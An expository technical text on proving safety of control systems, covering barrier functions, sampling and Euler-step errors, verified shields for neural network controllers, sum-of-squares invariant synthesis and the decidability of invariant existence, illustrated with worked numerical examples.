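For the car, the second derivative of E is 2a(a + 8) while it moves, which is at most 40. With T = 1 and γ = 1, the condition is Ė ≤ −E − 20. At 50 m and 20 m/s, it allows accelerations up to 1.5 m/s², slightly less than the exact limit of 1.61. Near the boundary, with less than 1.25 m of spare distance, the condition requires E to fall. Not even full braking can achieve this, so the quadratic program has no solution and a shield would have to switch to its fallback controller. With ten decisions per second, this threshold shrinks to 1.25 cm.

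Earlier methods computed margins from Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast the terms of the inequality can vary. Breeden and colleagues prove that their margin is at most half as large as an improved version of those earlier margins. In their simulations, a wheeled robot avoided an obstacle and a spacecraft turned to a new orientation in cases where the older method was too conservative to complete the task. Liu and colleagues extend the approach to high-order control barrier functions. They also add adjustable terms that make it easier to satisfy several requirements at once, since the margins for different requirements can conflict.

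*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the value of the barrier function at the start and end of each period, and adds a buffer for the time in between. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a weaker conclusion, that the system stays in a slightly larger set if holding the action causes a small enough error. For the car, a set slightly larger than v² ≤ 16d includes states from which it cannot stop, so a designer relying on this result has to start from a smaller set.

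### When the model's steps are approximate

All the calculations for steps so far used the car's exact update. Euler's method, which drops the term a/2, gives

d′ = d − v, v′ = v + a.

This underestimates how far an accelerating car travels. When the car is 50 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, a shield that uses this model approves an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². It predicts that the car will be 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 21.8 m/s, a speed from which it needs 29.7 m to stop. The car is actually 29.1 m away by then, so it hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s even if it brakes fully. The shield makes the same mistake for every acceleration between 1.61 and 1.91 m/s².

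For a braking car, Euler's method errs in the other direction. With a = −8 and v ≥ 8,

v′² − 16d′ = (v − 8)² − 16(d − v) = v² − 16d + 64.

Under full braking, E stays constant in the exact model but grows by 64 per step in the Euler model, which means losing 4 m of spare distance each step. From (25, 20), the Euler model leads to (5, 12), which is outside the set, so v² ≤ 16d is not inductive in that model, although it is in the exact one. An approximate model can thus make a verifier reject a correct invariant as well as approve an unsafe action.

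Shorter steps reduce the error. For a step of T seconds, the car's position is off by aT²/2, so at 2 m/s², ten steps of 0.1 s give a total error of 10 cm, compared with 1 m for a single 1 s step. In *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026), a study of robot motion planning, large Euler steps sometimes took simulated paths out of the certified set, but steps of 2 milliseconds never did. According to the paper, its safety theorem does not directly extend to the Euler version.

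Over unlimited time, small errors can still accumulate without bound. A point circling the origin at one radian per second stays at a constant distance from it, but each Euler step of length h multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h². With steps of 0.01 s, the squared distance doubles about every 70 seconds. The unit disc is therefore an invariant of the real motion but isn't inductive for any Euler step, however short.

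*One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (Bournez, 2026) gives an example where the step length changes the behaviour. A number z starts at 0 and changes at the rate 1 − 2z, so its true motion approaches 1/2. With Euler steps of length 1/2, z reaches 1/2 in one step and stays there, but with steps of length 1 it alternates between 0 and 1. If values above 0.9 are unsafe, the true motion is safe, but the model with steps of length 1 reaches an unsafe value.

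### Proofs that cover the real motion

The most direct remedy is to use the exact solution, as we did for the car. This is possible for any linear differential equation when the action is held constant between samples. We still need a separate argument to cover the time between samples.

Without a usable exact solution, a verifier can bound the error of the approximation. The car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s², so Euler's method overestimates the remaining distance by at most 1 m. Subtracting 1 m from each predicted distance makes the test sound. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the corrected test allows accelerations up to 1.54 m/s². *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) bounds the Euler error in a similar way, so that an inequality checked for discrete steps implies the corresponding inequality for the continuous motion.

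One can also look for a single barrier function that works for every step length. Bournez requires that no Euler step of length between 0 and 1 leaves the set E ≤ 0, even under small disturbances. The true motion is the limit of ever shorter Euler steps, so it cannot leave the set either. The first hot plate meets this requirement with E = x − 95. An Euler step of length h takes the temperature from x to (1 − h)x + 90h, a weighted average of x and 90, which cannot exceed 95 if x does not. The temperature still stays at or below 95 with a disturbance of up to 5 degrees per minute.

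A proof about the differential equation itself avoids steps. KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, supports such proofs. Its basic rule, for differential invariants, is that an inequality that holds at the start holds throughout the motion if its two sides change at rates that preserve it. For the braking car, v² and 16d both fall at the rate 16v, so v² ≤ 16d remains true however long the time between decisions.

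For other accelerations, the proof can introduce a clock t that starts at zero with each decision. While the car moves, its speed equals v₀ + at, because both sides start at v₀ and change at the rate a. Using this equation, the same rule proves that the distance equals d₀ − v₀t − at²/2. These are the formulas from the exact update, now proved for every moment up to the next decision. KeYmaera X can then combine this result with ordinary induction over the decisions.

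*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) proves safety for a system whose equations have no simple solution. A forest department has to keep populations of predators and prey above minimum levels, and it can add animals at unpredictable intervals. The populations follow the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which each species' growth depends on the number of the other. If the department raises both populations to the point where births and deaths balance, they stay there until it can next add animals, however long that takes.

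The basic rule does not directly apply to this balance point, because the rates of change are zero there but not elsewhere. Kabra and colleagues use a stronger rule. They assume that the populations are at the balance point and check that the first derivative and a finite number of higher ones are zero there. As the example of x³ shows, checking the first derivative alone is not enough in general. Their proof covers unlimited time, whereas a Lotka–Volterra problem in a 2025 competition for verification tools had a horizon of 3.64 time units.

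## Finding a controller and a polynomial invariant together

The barrier function for the braking car came from a known formula for its stopping distance. Most systems have no such formula, and the designer may have only a trained neural network that usually works, with no controller simple enough to verify. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues described a method that starts from such a network and finds both a simple controller and an inductive invariant for it. The method fills in two templates, which are formulas with unknown coefficients, one for the controller and one for a polynomial barrier function.

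The network remains unverified. The simple controller is its fallback, and by the shielding theorem, the shielded network keeps the system inside the invariant.

### Fitting a program to the network

The main example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that has to balance upright on a pivot. Its state consists of the angle η from the vertical and the angular velocity ω, and the controller applies a continuous action that speeds up or slows down the rotation. At the start, η is within 20° of zero and ω within 20° per second. States where either reaches 90 are unsafe. Zhu and colleagues use the controller template

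θ₁η + θ₂ω,

a linear program with two unknown coefficients. It does not have to perform as well as the network, only to keep the pendulum safe. As a reason to expect that a linear formula is enough for this, they point to earlier experiments in which robots with linear controllers could stand up but did not learn to walk efficiently.

The method chooses the coefficients by running the program in simulation and comparing its actions with the network's. In each state the program visits, the reward is the negative of the squared difference between the two actions, or a large fixed penalty if the state is unsafe. Because the program's actions determine which states it visits, the comparison includes states reached only through the program's mistakes.

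The search for a high score starts at θ = 0 and uses random trials. In each round, it draws a random direction δ and runs the program with the coefficients θ + νδ and θ − νδ, where ν is a small number. It then updates

θ ← θ + α · (score at θ + νδ − score at θ − νδ)/ν · δ,

where α controls the size of the update. Suppose there is one coefficient and the score is −(θ − 3)². At θ = 0, with ν = 0.1 and δ = 1, the two trials score −8.41 and −9.61, so θ moves up towards 3. The method needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

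For the pendulum, the search finds the program −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes the pendulum back to the left when it leans right and is moving further right. The program's high score comes from a finite number of simulated runs, so it does not prove that the program is safe.

### A polynomial with unknown coefficients

The template for the barrier function E contains every product of the state variables up to a chosen degree, each with its own unknown coefficient. For the pendulum and degree 2, it is

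E = c₁ + c₂η + c₃ω + c₄η² + c₅ηω + c₆ω².

A solver then looks for coefficients that make E at most zero in every initial state and positive in every unsafe state, with E(s′) ≤ E(s) for every step from s to s′.

The template's degree limits which sets it can describe. With degree 1, E ≤ 0 is a half-plane, which cannot work for the pendulum because a linear function that is positive at both η = −90° and η = 90° is also positive in between, where the initial states are. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He et al., 2024) reports that, with degree 1, this method's search failed on the paper's benchmarks.

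The number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree, especially when there are many variables. A degree-4 polynomial has 15 coefficients with 2 variables and 7,315 with 18.

For any given state, each of the three conditions is a linear inequality in the coefficients of E. The third is linear because the program is already fixed, so the next state s′ is a known function of s. If the solver had to find θ at the same time, θ would appear inside the powers in E(s′) and multiply the coefficients of E. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* that, for systems that move in steps, finding the controller can be a non-convex problem even when E is fixed. Zhu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fitting the program first.

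### Proving that a polynomial is never negative

Each condition requires some polynomial to be non-negative in infinitely many states. One way to prove this is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, it isn't obvious whether

p(x) = x⁴ − 4x³ + 5x² − 2x + 1

is ever negative. But p(x) = (x² − 2x)² + (x − 1)², so it cannot be.

A solver finds such squares by arranging the coefficients in a symmetric matrix. Its rows and columns stand for 1, x and x², and each entry is the coefficient of the product of its row and column:

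| | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −1 | t |
| **x** | −1 | 5 − 2t | −2 |
| **x²** | t | −2 | 1 |

The terms add up to p whatever t is, because x² arises in two ways, as 1 · x² and as x · x. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, p can be written as a sum of squares. In this example, that holds for t between 0 and 1/2, and t = 0 gives the squares above. Finding suitable entries is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem for which efficient solvers exist. If p has unknown coefficients of its own, they enter the matrix linearly, so the solver can compute them together with t. The same calculation can therefore find a barrier function as well as check one.

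The conditions on initial and unsafe states only have to hold in part of the state space. The polynomial 2 − x − x² is negative at x = 2, for instance, but not between −1 and 1. To prove this, we can write it as

2 − x − x² = ½(x − 1)² + (3/2)(1 − x²).

The first term is a square, and the second is non-negative whenever x lies in the interval. In general, the solver looks for sums of squares to multiply by the inequalities that describe the region. A theorem by Mihai Putinar, which Chaubey and colleagues use, guarantees that this form of proof exists for every polynomial strictly positive on a bounded region, provided a technical condition on the region's description holds. A solver has to limit the degree of the squares, which the theorem does not, so a proof of higher degree may still exist when the solver finds nothing.

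The calculation can involve polynomials of higher degree than the template. If the system's motion contains a cubic term and E has degree 4, E(s′) has degree 12. With two variables, the matrix has 28 rows, one for each product of degree 6 or less.

### Why E must never increase

The definition of an invariant requires only that a step from a state with E ≤ 0 lead to a state with E ≤ 0. Functions that meet this weaker condition do not form a convex set, as two functions F and G on a single step from p to q show:

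| Function | Value at p | Value at q | Step from E ≤ 0 to E > 0? | Increases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 5 | no | yes |
| G | −3 | −1 | no | yes |
| Average of F and G | −1 | 2 | yes | yes |

F and G both meet the weaker condition, but their average does not. Averaging does preserve the condition that E never increases, as well as the conditions on initial and unsafe states, so the complete search is convex.

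The drawback is that the solver has to reject functions like G, whose value rises during the step even though the system stays inside the invariant, and functions that rise somewhere outside the invariant, where the system never goes. The solver may then find no invariant, or only a smaller one, which makes the shield intervene more often.

Kong and colleagues note that verifiers usually handle non-convex conditions with general-purpose logical solvers, which tend to be much slower. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) generalises their exponential condition to a family of weaker conditions that are still convex. It also combines two functions into one safety proof when neither is a barrier certificate by itself.

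"Convex" here describes the set of suitable functions, not the shape of the invariant. The three conditions do not require safe regions to be convex, although Shi and colleagues write that this method does. For example, the polynomial (x² − 4)² − 1 is at most zero on two separate intervals, one around −2 and one around 2.

### Covering the initial states piece by piece

A single linear program with a single polynomial invariant may not cover all the initial states. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a loop:

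1. Pick an initial state that none of the invariants found so far contains.
2. Draw a box around it, at first large enough to contain all the initial states.
3. Fit a program for the initial states in the box and look for an invariant that contains them.
4. If there is none, halve the box and repeat step 3. Otherwise, store the program with its invariant and return to step 1.

The loop ends when the invariants together contain every initial state. It is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which a program proposes a solution, checks it, and uses any counterexample to improve the next proposal. Here the counterexample is an initial state outside all the stored invariants.

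Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. Its position x and velocity y change at the rates

ẋ = y, ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a,

where a is the action. Initially, x lies between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. States where x or y is outside the range from −5 to 5 are unsafe. The loop first finds the program P₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y and the invariant E₁ ≤ 0, with

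E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680.

This invariant misses the initial state x = 2.249, y = 2, where E₁ is about +1,129. Starting from that state, the loop finds P₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y and the invariant E₂ ≤ 0, with

E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619.

The two invariants together contain all the initial states, so the loop ends. Neither could do so alone, as the corners of the initial region show:

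| Initial state (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ | Program used |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | +213 | P₁ |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | +105 | P₁ |
| (2.249, 2) | +1,129 | −164 | P₂ |
| (2.5, −2) | +561 | −105 | P₂ |
| (2.5, 2) | +1,678 | −7 | P₂ |

The combined controller uses P₁ wherever E₁ ≤ 0, and P₂ in the remaining states where E₂ ≤ 0. The union of the two sets is inductive for this controller, because each program keeps the system in its own invariant where it is used. The controller may switch from P₂ to P₁ but never back, because P₁ keeps the system in the set E₁ ≤ 0.

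The order of the checks matters because P₂ has no guarantee in states where only E₁ ≤ 0, and using it there could take the system out of the union.

The state that E₁ misses is safe under P₁. Let V = y²/2 + 0.305x² + x⁴/4. Under P₁, the rate of change of V is −2.01y², which is never positive, so V ≤ 10 is an invariant of the continuous motion. It contains (2.249, 2), where V is about 9.94, and no state in it has a speed above 4.5 or a position beyond 2.4. The solver happened to find a different invariant. No set of the form V ≤ c could have replaced both, because it would have to include the corner (2.5, 2), where V is about 13.7, and the set V ≤ 13.7 also includes the unsafe state (0, 5.2).

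The loop is not guaranteed to end. If no controller can keep the system safe from some initial state, the loop can go on halving the box around that state forever. The same can happen around a state from which the system can be kept safe, if no program that fits the template has an invariant of the chosen degree.

The loop does end if the initial region is bounded and step 3 succeeds for every box below some fixed size. Each stored invariant then covers all initial states within some minimum distance of the state it started from. Each later starting state is therefore at least that far from all earlier ones, and only finitely many such states fit into a bounded region.

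### Results on fifteen systems

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 variables, among them a satellite, a model of blood sugar in diabetic patients and platoons of four and eight cars. They ran each network 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, or 5 million decisions in total. Seven of the networks never failed, even without a shield. The other eight all entered unsafe states, but none did with a shield. Here are four of them:

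| System | Variables | Failures without shield | Interventions by shield | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 6% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21% |

The quadcopter's shield intervened about once for every failure of the unshielded network. The shield for the oscillator, a different system from the Duffing example, intervened about 250 times per failure but still accepted 98% of the network's decisions. The paper's introduction gives the typical overhead as a few percent, which is fair for most of the systems, though a few came close to 10% and the oscillator was well above that.

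The network is still useful once the program has a proof, because the shielded networks brought their systems to a steady state faster than the programs did alone. On the cart, the shielded network took an average of 681 steps, while the program took 1,913.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed the safety requirement after training. Under the original limits of 90° and 90° per second, the shield never had to override the pendulum's network. They then tightened the limits to 30° and 30° per second, as might suit a Segway, and kept the old network. Without a shield, the network entered the newly unsafe states 41 times in 1,000 runs. A shield built from a new program and invariant prevented all such failures and overrode 414 of the 5 million decisions. The paper reports that fitting a new program was much easier than retraining the network.

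A separate experiment varied the degree of the polynomial. Within the time limit, the solver found no invariants of degree 2 for a pendulum or a self-driving car, but found them at degrees 4 and 8. Raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced the pendulum's interventions from 40,542 to 30,787, since a more flexible polynomial can describe a larger invariant. These counts come from a different setup and are not comparable with the ones above. For the car, the same change reduced interventions by only 4%, while the added running time rose from 7% to 27%. For the eight-car platoon, the solver found invariants of degrees 2 and 4 but none of degree 8.

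### What the proof and the simulations share

The shielded runs had no failures, but this is weak evidence about how safe the shields would be on real pendulums and cars. The proofs concern a model that advances in fixed Euler steps of 0.01 seconds, and the simulations use the same kind of model. If the shield's model matches the simulator's, the theorem rules out failures, so a failure could only have revealed a mistake in the proof or the software. The simulations are useful for measuring what the theorem doesn't cover, such as how often a shield intervenes and how much time it takes.

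Besides the Euler error, a second approximation makes the pendulum model differ from real motion. Gravity acts on a leaning pendulum in proportion to sin η, which isn't a polynomial, so Zhu and colleagues replace such terms with Taylor expansions. The cubic expansion η − η³/6 is off by less than 0.1% at 30°, but by 7.5% at 90°. The method allows for a bounded disturbance, which could account for both errors, but someone would first have to prove a bound on them.

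The published polynomials are also not exact proofs, because their coefficients are rounded. With the printed coefficients, one Euler step under P₂ from (2.3, −1) raises E₂ from −306.52 to −306.47, although E₂ should never increase. The printed E₁ is negative at (0, −40), deep in the unsafe set, where it should be positive. Rounding can explain both errors. For instance, a term of 0.03y⁴ would make E₁ positive at (0, −40) but would disappear when rounded to one decimal place. Semidefinite solvers also round, so a rigorous proof requires a final exact-arithmetic check of the coefficients that the shield will use.

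### Cheaper shields with a weaker guarantee

Evaluating a polynomial with many terms at every step takes time, and a small invariant causes unnecessary interventions. Shi and colleagues address both problems with a system called Aegis, whose shield compares the network's action with that of a verified linear program. If the two differ by more than a threshold λ, the shield uses the program's action.

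Aegis obtains the linear program through its own counterexample-guided loop. It approximates the system with a linear model and starts with a standard controller for such models. It computes the set of states from which this controller stays safe forever. Initial states outside this set are counterexamples, and Aegis adjusts the controller until none remain.

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the method of Zhu and colleagues on eight systems, again with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Both kinds of shield prevented all failures. Aegis intervened 313 times per system on average, compared with 473 times for the polynomial shields, and added less than half as much running time. It also took a third of the time to construct.

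However, the Aegis shield no longer checks whether the next state lies in an invariant, so the shielding theorem does not apply to it. Aegis chooses the threshold λ in simulation, looking for a value that leads to no failures and few unnecessary interventions. The proof covers only the linear program, not its combination with a network that may deviate from it by up to λ at every step. With the same linear program but randomly chosen thresholds, the systems failed in an average of 117 out of 1,000 runs. One could restore the guarantee by treating the deviation as a disturbance of size λ and proving that the program keeps the system in some invariant despite it.

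Even with fewer interventions, the networks lost most of their speed advantage under an Aegis shield. They took an average of 23.6 steps to reach a steady state with the shield and 13.3 without it, while the linear programs alone took 25.1.

### Exact models and joint search

Chaubey and colleagues remove the need for Taylor expansions. For a robot with heading θ that turns at the rate ω, they introduce the new variables c = cos θ and s = sin θ. These change at the rates

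ċ = −sω, ṡ = cω,

which are polynomials, and they always satisfy c² + s² = 1. The new system describes the original motion exactly, at the cost of extra variables. The solver only has to consider states where the equation holds.

Euler steps would violate this equation, just as they move a circling point away from the origin, and would produce states that correspond to no heading. Chaubey and colleagues therefore prove invariance for the differential equation. To account for the time between decisions, they add a safety margin to the shield, using the method of Breeden and colleagues.

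The new variables c and s also have the same values at headings of −180° and 180°, which are the same direction. A polynomial in the angle itself can have different values at these two headings. In one test of a method that used the angle directly, the barrier function had opposite signs at the two headings in 39% of 10,000 pairs, so the same physical state was both inside and outside the invariant. An extra constraint on the coefficients fixed this.

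The method also searches for the controller and the barrier function jointly, without a neural network to imitate. In continuous time, their unknown coefficients still multiply each other, so the joint problem isn't convex. Fixing either one, together with certain auxiliary multipliers, makes it convex. The algorithm therefore alternates between improving the barrier function and improving the controller, keeping the other fixed. Each new invariant must contain the previous one, so the invariant never shrinks, but the algorithm can stall before it reaches the largest possible invariant. It also needs an initial controller for which the first step succeeds.

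On models of a turning vehicle and a drone moving in a plane, using the exact variables led to larger invariants than using piecewise polynomial approximations. The shield kept every simulated run safe. Its guarantee depends on finding a permitted action at each decision. It always found one in the tests, but Chaubey and colleagues do not prove that it always will.

### More variables and safer training

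Polynomial templates become impractical for systems with many variables. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Xiong and Jagannathan, two of the four researchers behind the 2019 method, report a method that handles hundreds of dimensions for linear systems with random disturbances. The 2019 method starts with a trained network, whereas the 2021 method computes the verified shield first and uses it to constrain the network's training. Shi and colleagues write that shields from this approach occasionally let unsafe commands through.

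The 2019 method also separates imitation from verification. It first trains the program to imitate the network, and if the proof fails, it only shrinks the box and repeats the imitation. Marvel, the system presented in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification*, uses the verifier's result more directly. It approximates the worst-case safety violation and adjusts the program's coefficients to reduce it, the way training reduces a neural network's error.

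*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu et al., 2024) also trains several verified controllers for different initial states, because a single controller that works for all of them is extremely hard to learn in complex systems. Its proofs cover a limited number of steps, up to ten times as many as those of earlier methods.

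## What can be decided about invariants

For the eight-car platoon in the previous section, the solver found polynomial invariants of degrees 2 and 4 but none of degree 8. Yet a polynomial of degree 4 also fits the template of degree 8, with zeros for the extra coefficients. Unless the program under verification had changed, an invariant existed and the solver missed it. In other cases, a search fails because no invariant fits the template, or because the system is unsafe. It helps to separate three questions:

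- Is a given set an inductive invariant?
- Does the system have an inductive invariant of a given form?
- Is the system safe?

A question is decidable for a class of systems if a single algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every system in the class. If no such algorithm exists, the question is undecidable, although it may still be easy to answer for many individual systems.

Since every safe system has some inductive invariant, the last two questions have the same answer if we allow any set of states as a candidate invariant. The answers can differ once we restrict the invariant's form, for example to polynomials of degree 4.

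### Checking a given set

A set is not an inductive invariant if it excludes an initial state, contains an unsafe state, or the system can leave it in one step. If polynomial equations and inequalities describe the system and the set, each of these counterexamples is a real solution of such equations and inequalities. In 1948, Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides the truth of every statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for every real x" and "there is a real x". This algorithm can therefore decide whether the set is an inductive invariant.

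The algorithm works by quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement about all x, or about some x, with an equivalent one that doesn't mention x. For example, "x² + bx + 1 ≥ 0 for every real x" becomes b² ≤ 4.

Continuous states are an advantage for decidability. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution.

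However, the best-known general method for quantifier elimination can take doubly exponential time in the number of variables n. Its running time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 256 for three variables and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for six. Checking an invariant for a fixed controller is easier because it involves only "for every", and faster algorithms exist for that case. Controlled invariance mixes the quantifiers ("for every state, there is an action"), and a disturbance adds another "for every". Tarski's theorem still applies, but each change of quantifier increases the worst-case running time.

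Sines can make even the first question undecidable. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, a formula with sines can express Matiyasevich's equations. This requires x to have an unlimited range, which a robot's heading does not have. Introducing new variables for the heading's sine and cosine, as in the previous section, can also turn the model back into a polynomial one. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that an algorithm can decide formulas with exponentials, which appear in the solutions of linear differential equations, if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. Practical tools such as that of Taheri and colleagues use solvers that accept these functions but may give approximate answers, or replace the functions with Taylor polynomials.

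### Solving for the unknown coefficients

Quantifier elimination can also answer the second question if the form is a fixed template. Take the car that starts at 20 m/s, between 100 and 200 m from the obstacle, and always brakes at −8 m/s². Let the template be v² ≤ kd, with one unknown coefficient k. The initial states satisfy it if 400 ≤ 100k. While the car is moving at 8 m/s or more, one step changes v² − kd by

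(k − 16)(v − 4),

so the set is closed under these steps exactly if k ≤ 16. Slower cars lead to the same limit. Eliminating d and v therefore turns "v² ≤ kd is an inductive invariant" into 4 ≤ k ≤ 16, which describes every solution at once. If the car could start at 24 m, k would have to be at least 16.7, and the empty range would prove that no invariant of this form exists. In that case the car really is unsafe, because it needs 25 m to stop.

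The template v ≤ kd has no solution either, even though the car that starts at 100 m is safe. With k = 0.2, for instance, the set contains (300, 60) but not the next state, (244, 52), because 52 is more than 0.2 × 244. Other values of k also fail, but at different speeds. If we add the condition v ≤ 20 to the template, every k from 0.2 to 0.5 works.

The same method works for polyhedra, which are sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities, as long as the template limits the number of inequalities. Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, notes that it is then decidable whether a suitable invariant exists for real variables and polynomial steps, but that quantifier elimination does not scale in practice.

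### A parabola that polyhedra cannot separate

A system with two variables, x and y, starts at (0, 0). Each step replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + 2x + 1, using the old value of x. States with y > x² are unsafe. The run visits (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on. The set y = x² is an inductive invariant because (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1.

No finite union of polyhedra is an inductive invariant for this system. The union would have to contain infinitely many points of the parabola, so one of the polyhedra would contain at least two of them. A polyhedron is convex, so it would also contain the line segment between them, which lies above the parabola. The segment from (1, 1) to (3, 9), for example, passes through the unsafe state (2, 5).

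A search that is limited to polyhedra can therefore go on forever although the system is safe and a single equation proves it.

### The Monniaux problem

David Monniaux asked whether an algorithm can decide if a program has a suitable polyhedral invariant, with no limit on the number of inequalities. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "Monniaux problem" for a class of such questions, one for each combination of program type and family of sets.

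Monniaux's own question was open until September 2026. In the essay *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, Monniaux (2022) reported that he and several other researchers had tried and failed to answer it. He had settled only a version in which the program may test a quadratic equation, and the proof depended on the parabola.

Suppose that the states below the parabola are unsafe instead of those above it. The system simulates a computer program in additional variables and moves along the parabola as long as the program runs. If the program stops, the system visits only finitely many points, and the polygon with these points as corners contains nothing below the parabola. If the program never stops, a polyhedron that contains all the points must extend to the right without end. It has finitely many edges, so its lower boundary eventually becomes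 a straight line. The parabola rises above this line, so the polyhedron contains unsafe states. A polyhedral invariant therefore exists exactly if the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

The polygon also contains points above the parabola, which no run visits, and their successors could lie outside the polygon. The earlier proof avoided this by allowing a step only where the quadratic equation holds. The 2026 proof needs only linear conditions. After each step, the system copies x and y and steps the copy backwards. With our parabola, each backward step would replace (x, y) by (x − 1, y − 2x + 1), which leaves y − x² unchanged. A copy of (2, 4) ends at (0, 0), a copy of (2, 5) at (0, 1), and a copy of (2, 3) at (0, −1). The simulated program continues only if the copy ends at (0, 0), and a copy that ends with y below zero leads to an unsafe state.

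Monniaux proved that it is undecidable whether a program with linear arithmetic over integers or rational numbers has a polyhedral invariant, even for deterministic programs with only six numerical variables. The question is decidable for one variable and still open for two to five. An algorithm can try all polyhedra one after another and stop at the first invariant, but it runs forever if there is none.

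Fijalkow and colleagues studied programs without conditions. Each step multiplies the state by one of several given matrices, chosen arbitrarily. There is one initial state and one unsafe state, and the invariant may be any finite union of polyhedra. No algorithm can decide whether such an invariant exists, even with two matrices. Their proof also works for sets described by polynomial inequalities of any degree, so allowing curved boundaries doesn't make the question decidable. With a single matrix, the question is decidable when the invariant must be closed, meaning that it contains its boundary.

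In one of their examples, a point rotates around the origin by an angle that never brings it back to an earlier position. The point comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle, and the only union of polyhedra that contains the starting point and is closed under the rotation is the whole plane. The circle itself is also an invariant, and it excludes any unsafe state not on it. If the point also moves outward by about 12% at each step, polyhedra are sufficient. One such invariant consists of the outside of a large enough polygon and the few points that the run visits before it gets there.

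| Steps | Form of the invariant | Existence |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, real variables | polyhedron with a fixed maximum number of faces | decidable |
| Linear with linear conditions, integer or rational variables | any polyhedron | undecidable |
| Choice of two matrices | any finite union of polyhedra | undecidable |
| One matrix | closed finite union of polyhedra | decidable |
| Choice of several matrices | polynomial equations | decidable |

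The last row comes from earlier work cited in *Porous Invariants* (2021), which points out that the safety question for these systems is undecidable. An algorithm can always decide whether an invariant of this form exists, but if none does, the system may or may not be safe.

### Families with a best approximation

Ranzato shows that a search through a family of sets can be conclusive if, for every set of states, the family contains a smallest member that includes it. Intervals have this property, but polygons do not, because we can always cut a corner off a polygon around a disc to get a smaller polygon that still contains the disc.

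For such a family, we can start with the smallest member that contains the initial states, then repeatedly add the successors and take the smallest member that contains everything so far. Ranzato proves that an invariant in the family exists if and only if the result contains no unsafe state. If the process ends and each step is computable, this decides the second question. Ranzato applies the theorem to two families used in program analysis, one that records which variables are constant and one that consists of linear equations.

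With linear equations, the process always ends, because each round that changes the set also raises its dimension. For the parabola system, the process starts with the point (0, 0). The successor (1, 1) enlarges this to the line y = x. That line has a successor, (2, 4), that is not on it, so the next set is the whole plane. The plane contains unsafe states, so no linear equations describe an invariant here.

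### Why safety itself is undecidable

The third question is undecidable even for systems with very simple motion. *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives* (Asarin, Maler and Pnueli) studies systems that divide space into finitely many polyhedral regions, each with one constant velocity, so a point moves in a straight line and changes direction only at the boundary between two regions. Whether any point from one polyhedral set reaches a second such set is decidable in two dimensions but undecidable in three or more.

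Asarin and Maler explain in *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy* how such a system can simulate a computer. It stores a stack of zeros and ones as the binary digits of a coordinate. The stack 1, 0, 1, with the first digit on top, becomes 1/2 + 0/4 + 1/8 = 0.625. To put a 0 on top, the system halves the number, and to remove the top digit, it doubles the number and subtracts that digit. Suitably arranged regions deflect the moving point so that its coordinate changes in this way. Two stacks are enough to simulate any computer program, and the point reaches a chosen target if and only if the program stops.

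With more dimensions, the problem becomes even harder. Asarin and Maler construct a spiral in which each round halves a distance x and takes 2.5x time units. If x starts at 1, the rounds take 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 time units and so on, so a point completes infinitely many rounds in 5 time units. A system can use such a spiral to finish an endless computation in finite time. Following the point from one region to the next would then never reveal that it reaches its target.

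The construction stores unlimited information in a single coordinate. A stack of 100 binary digits requires a precision of about 10⁻³⁰, which no physical machine has. The theorem therefore concerns exact models and does not show that the safety of a real car is undecidable. But verification tools work with exact models, so the limit applies to them.

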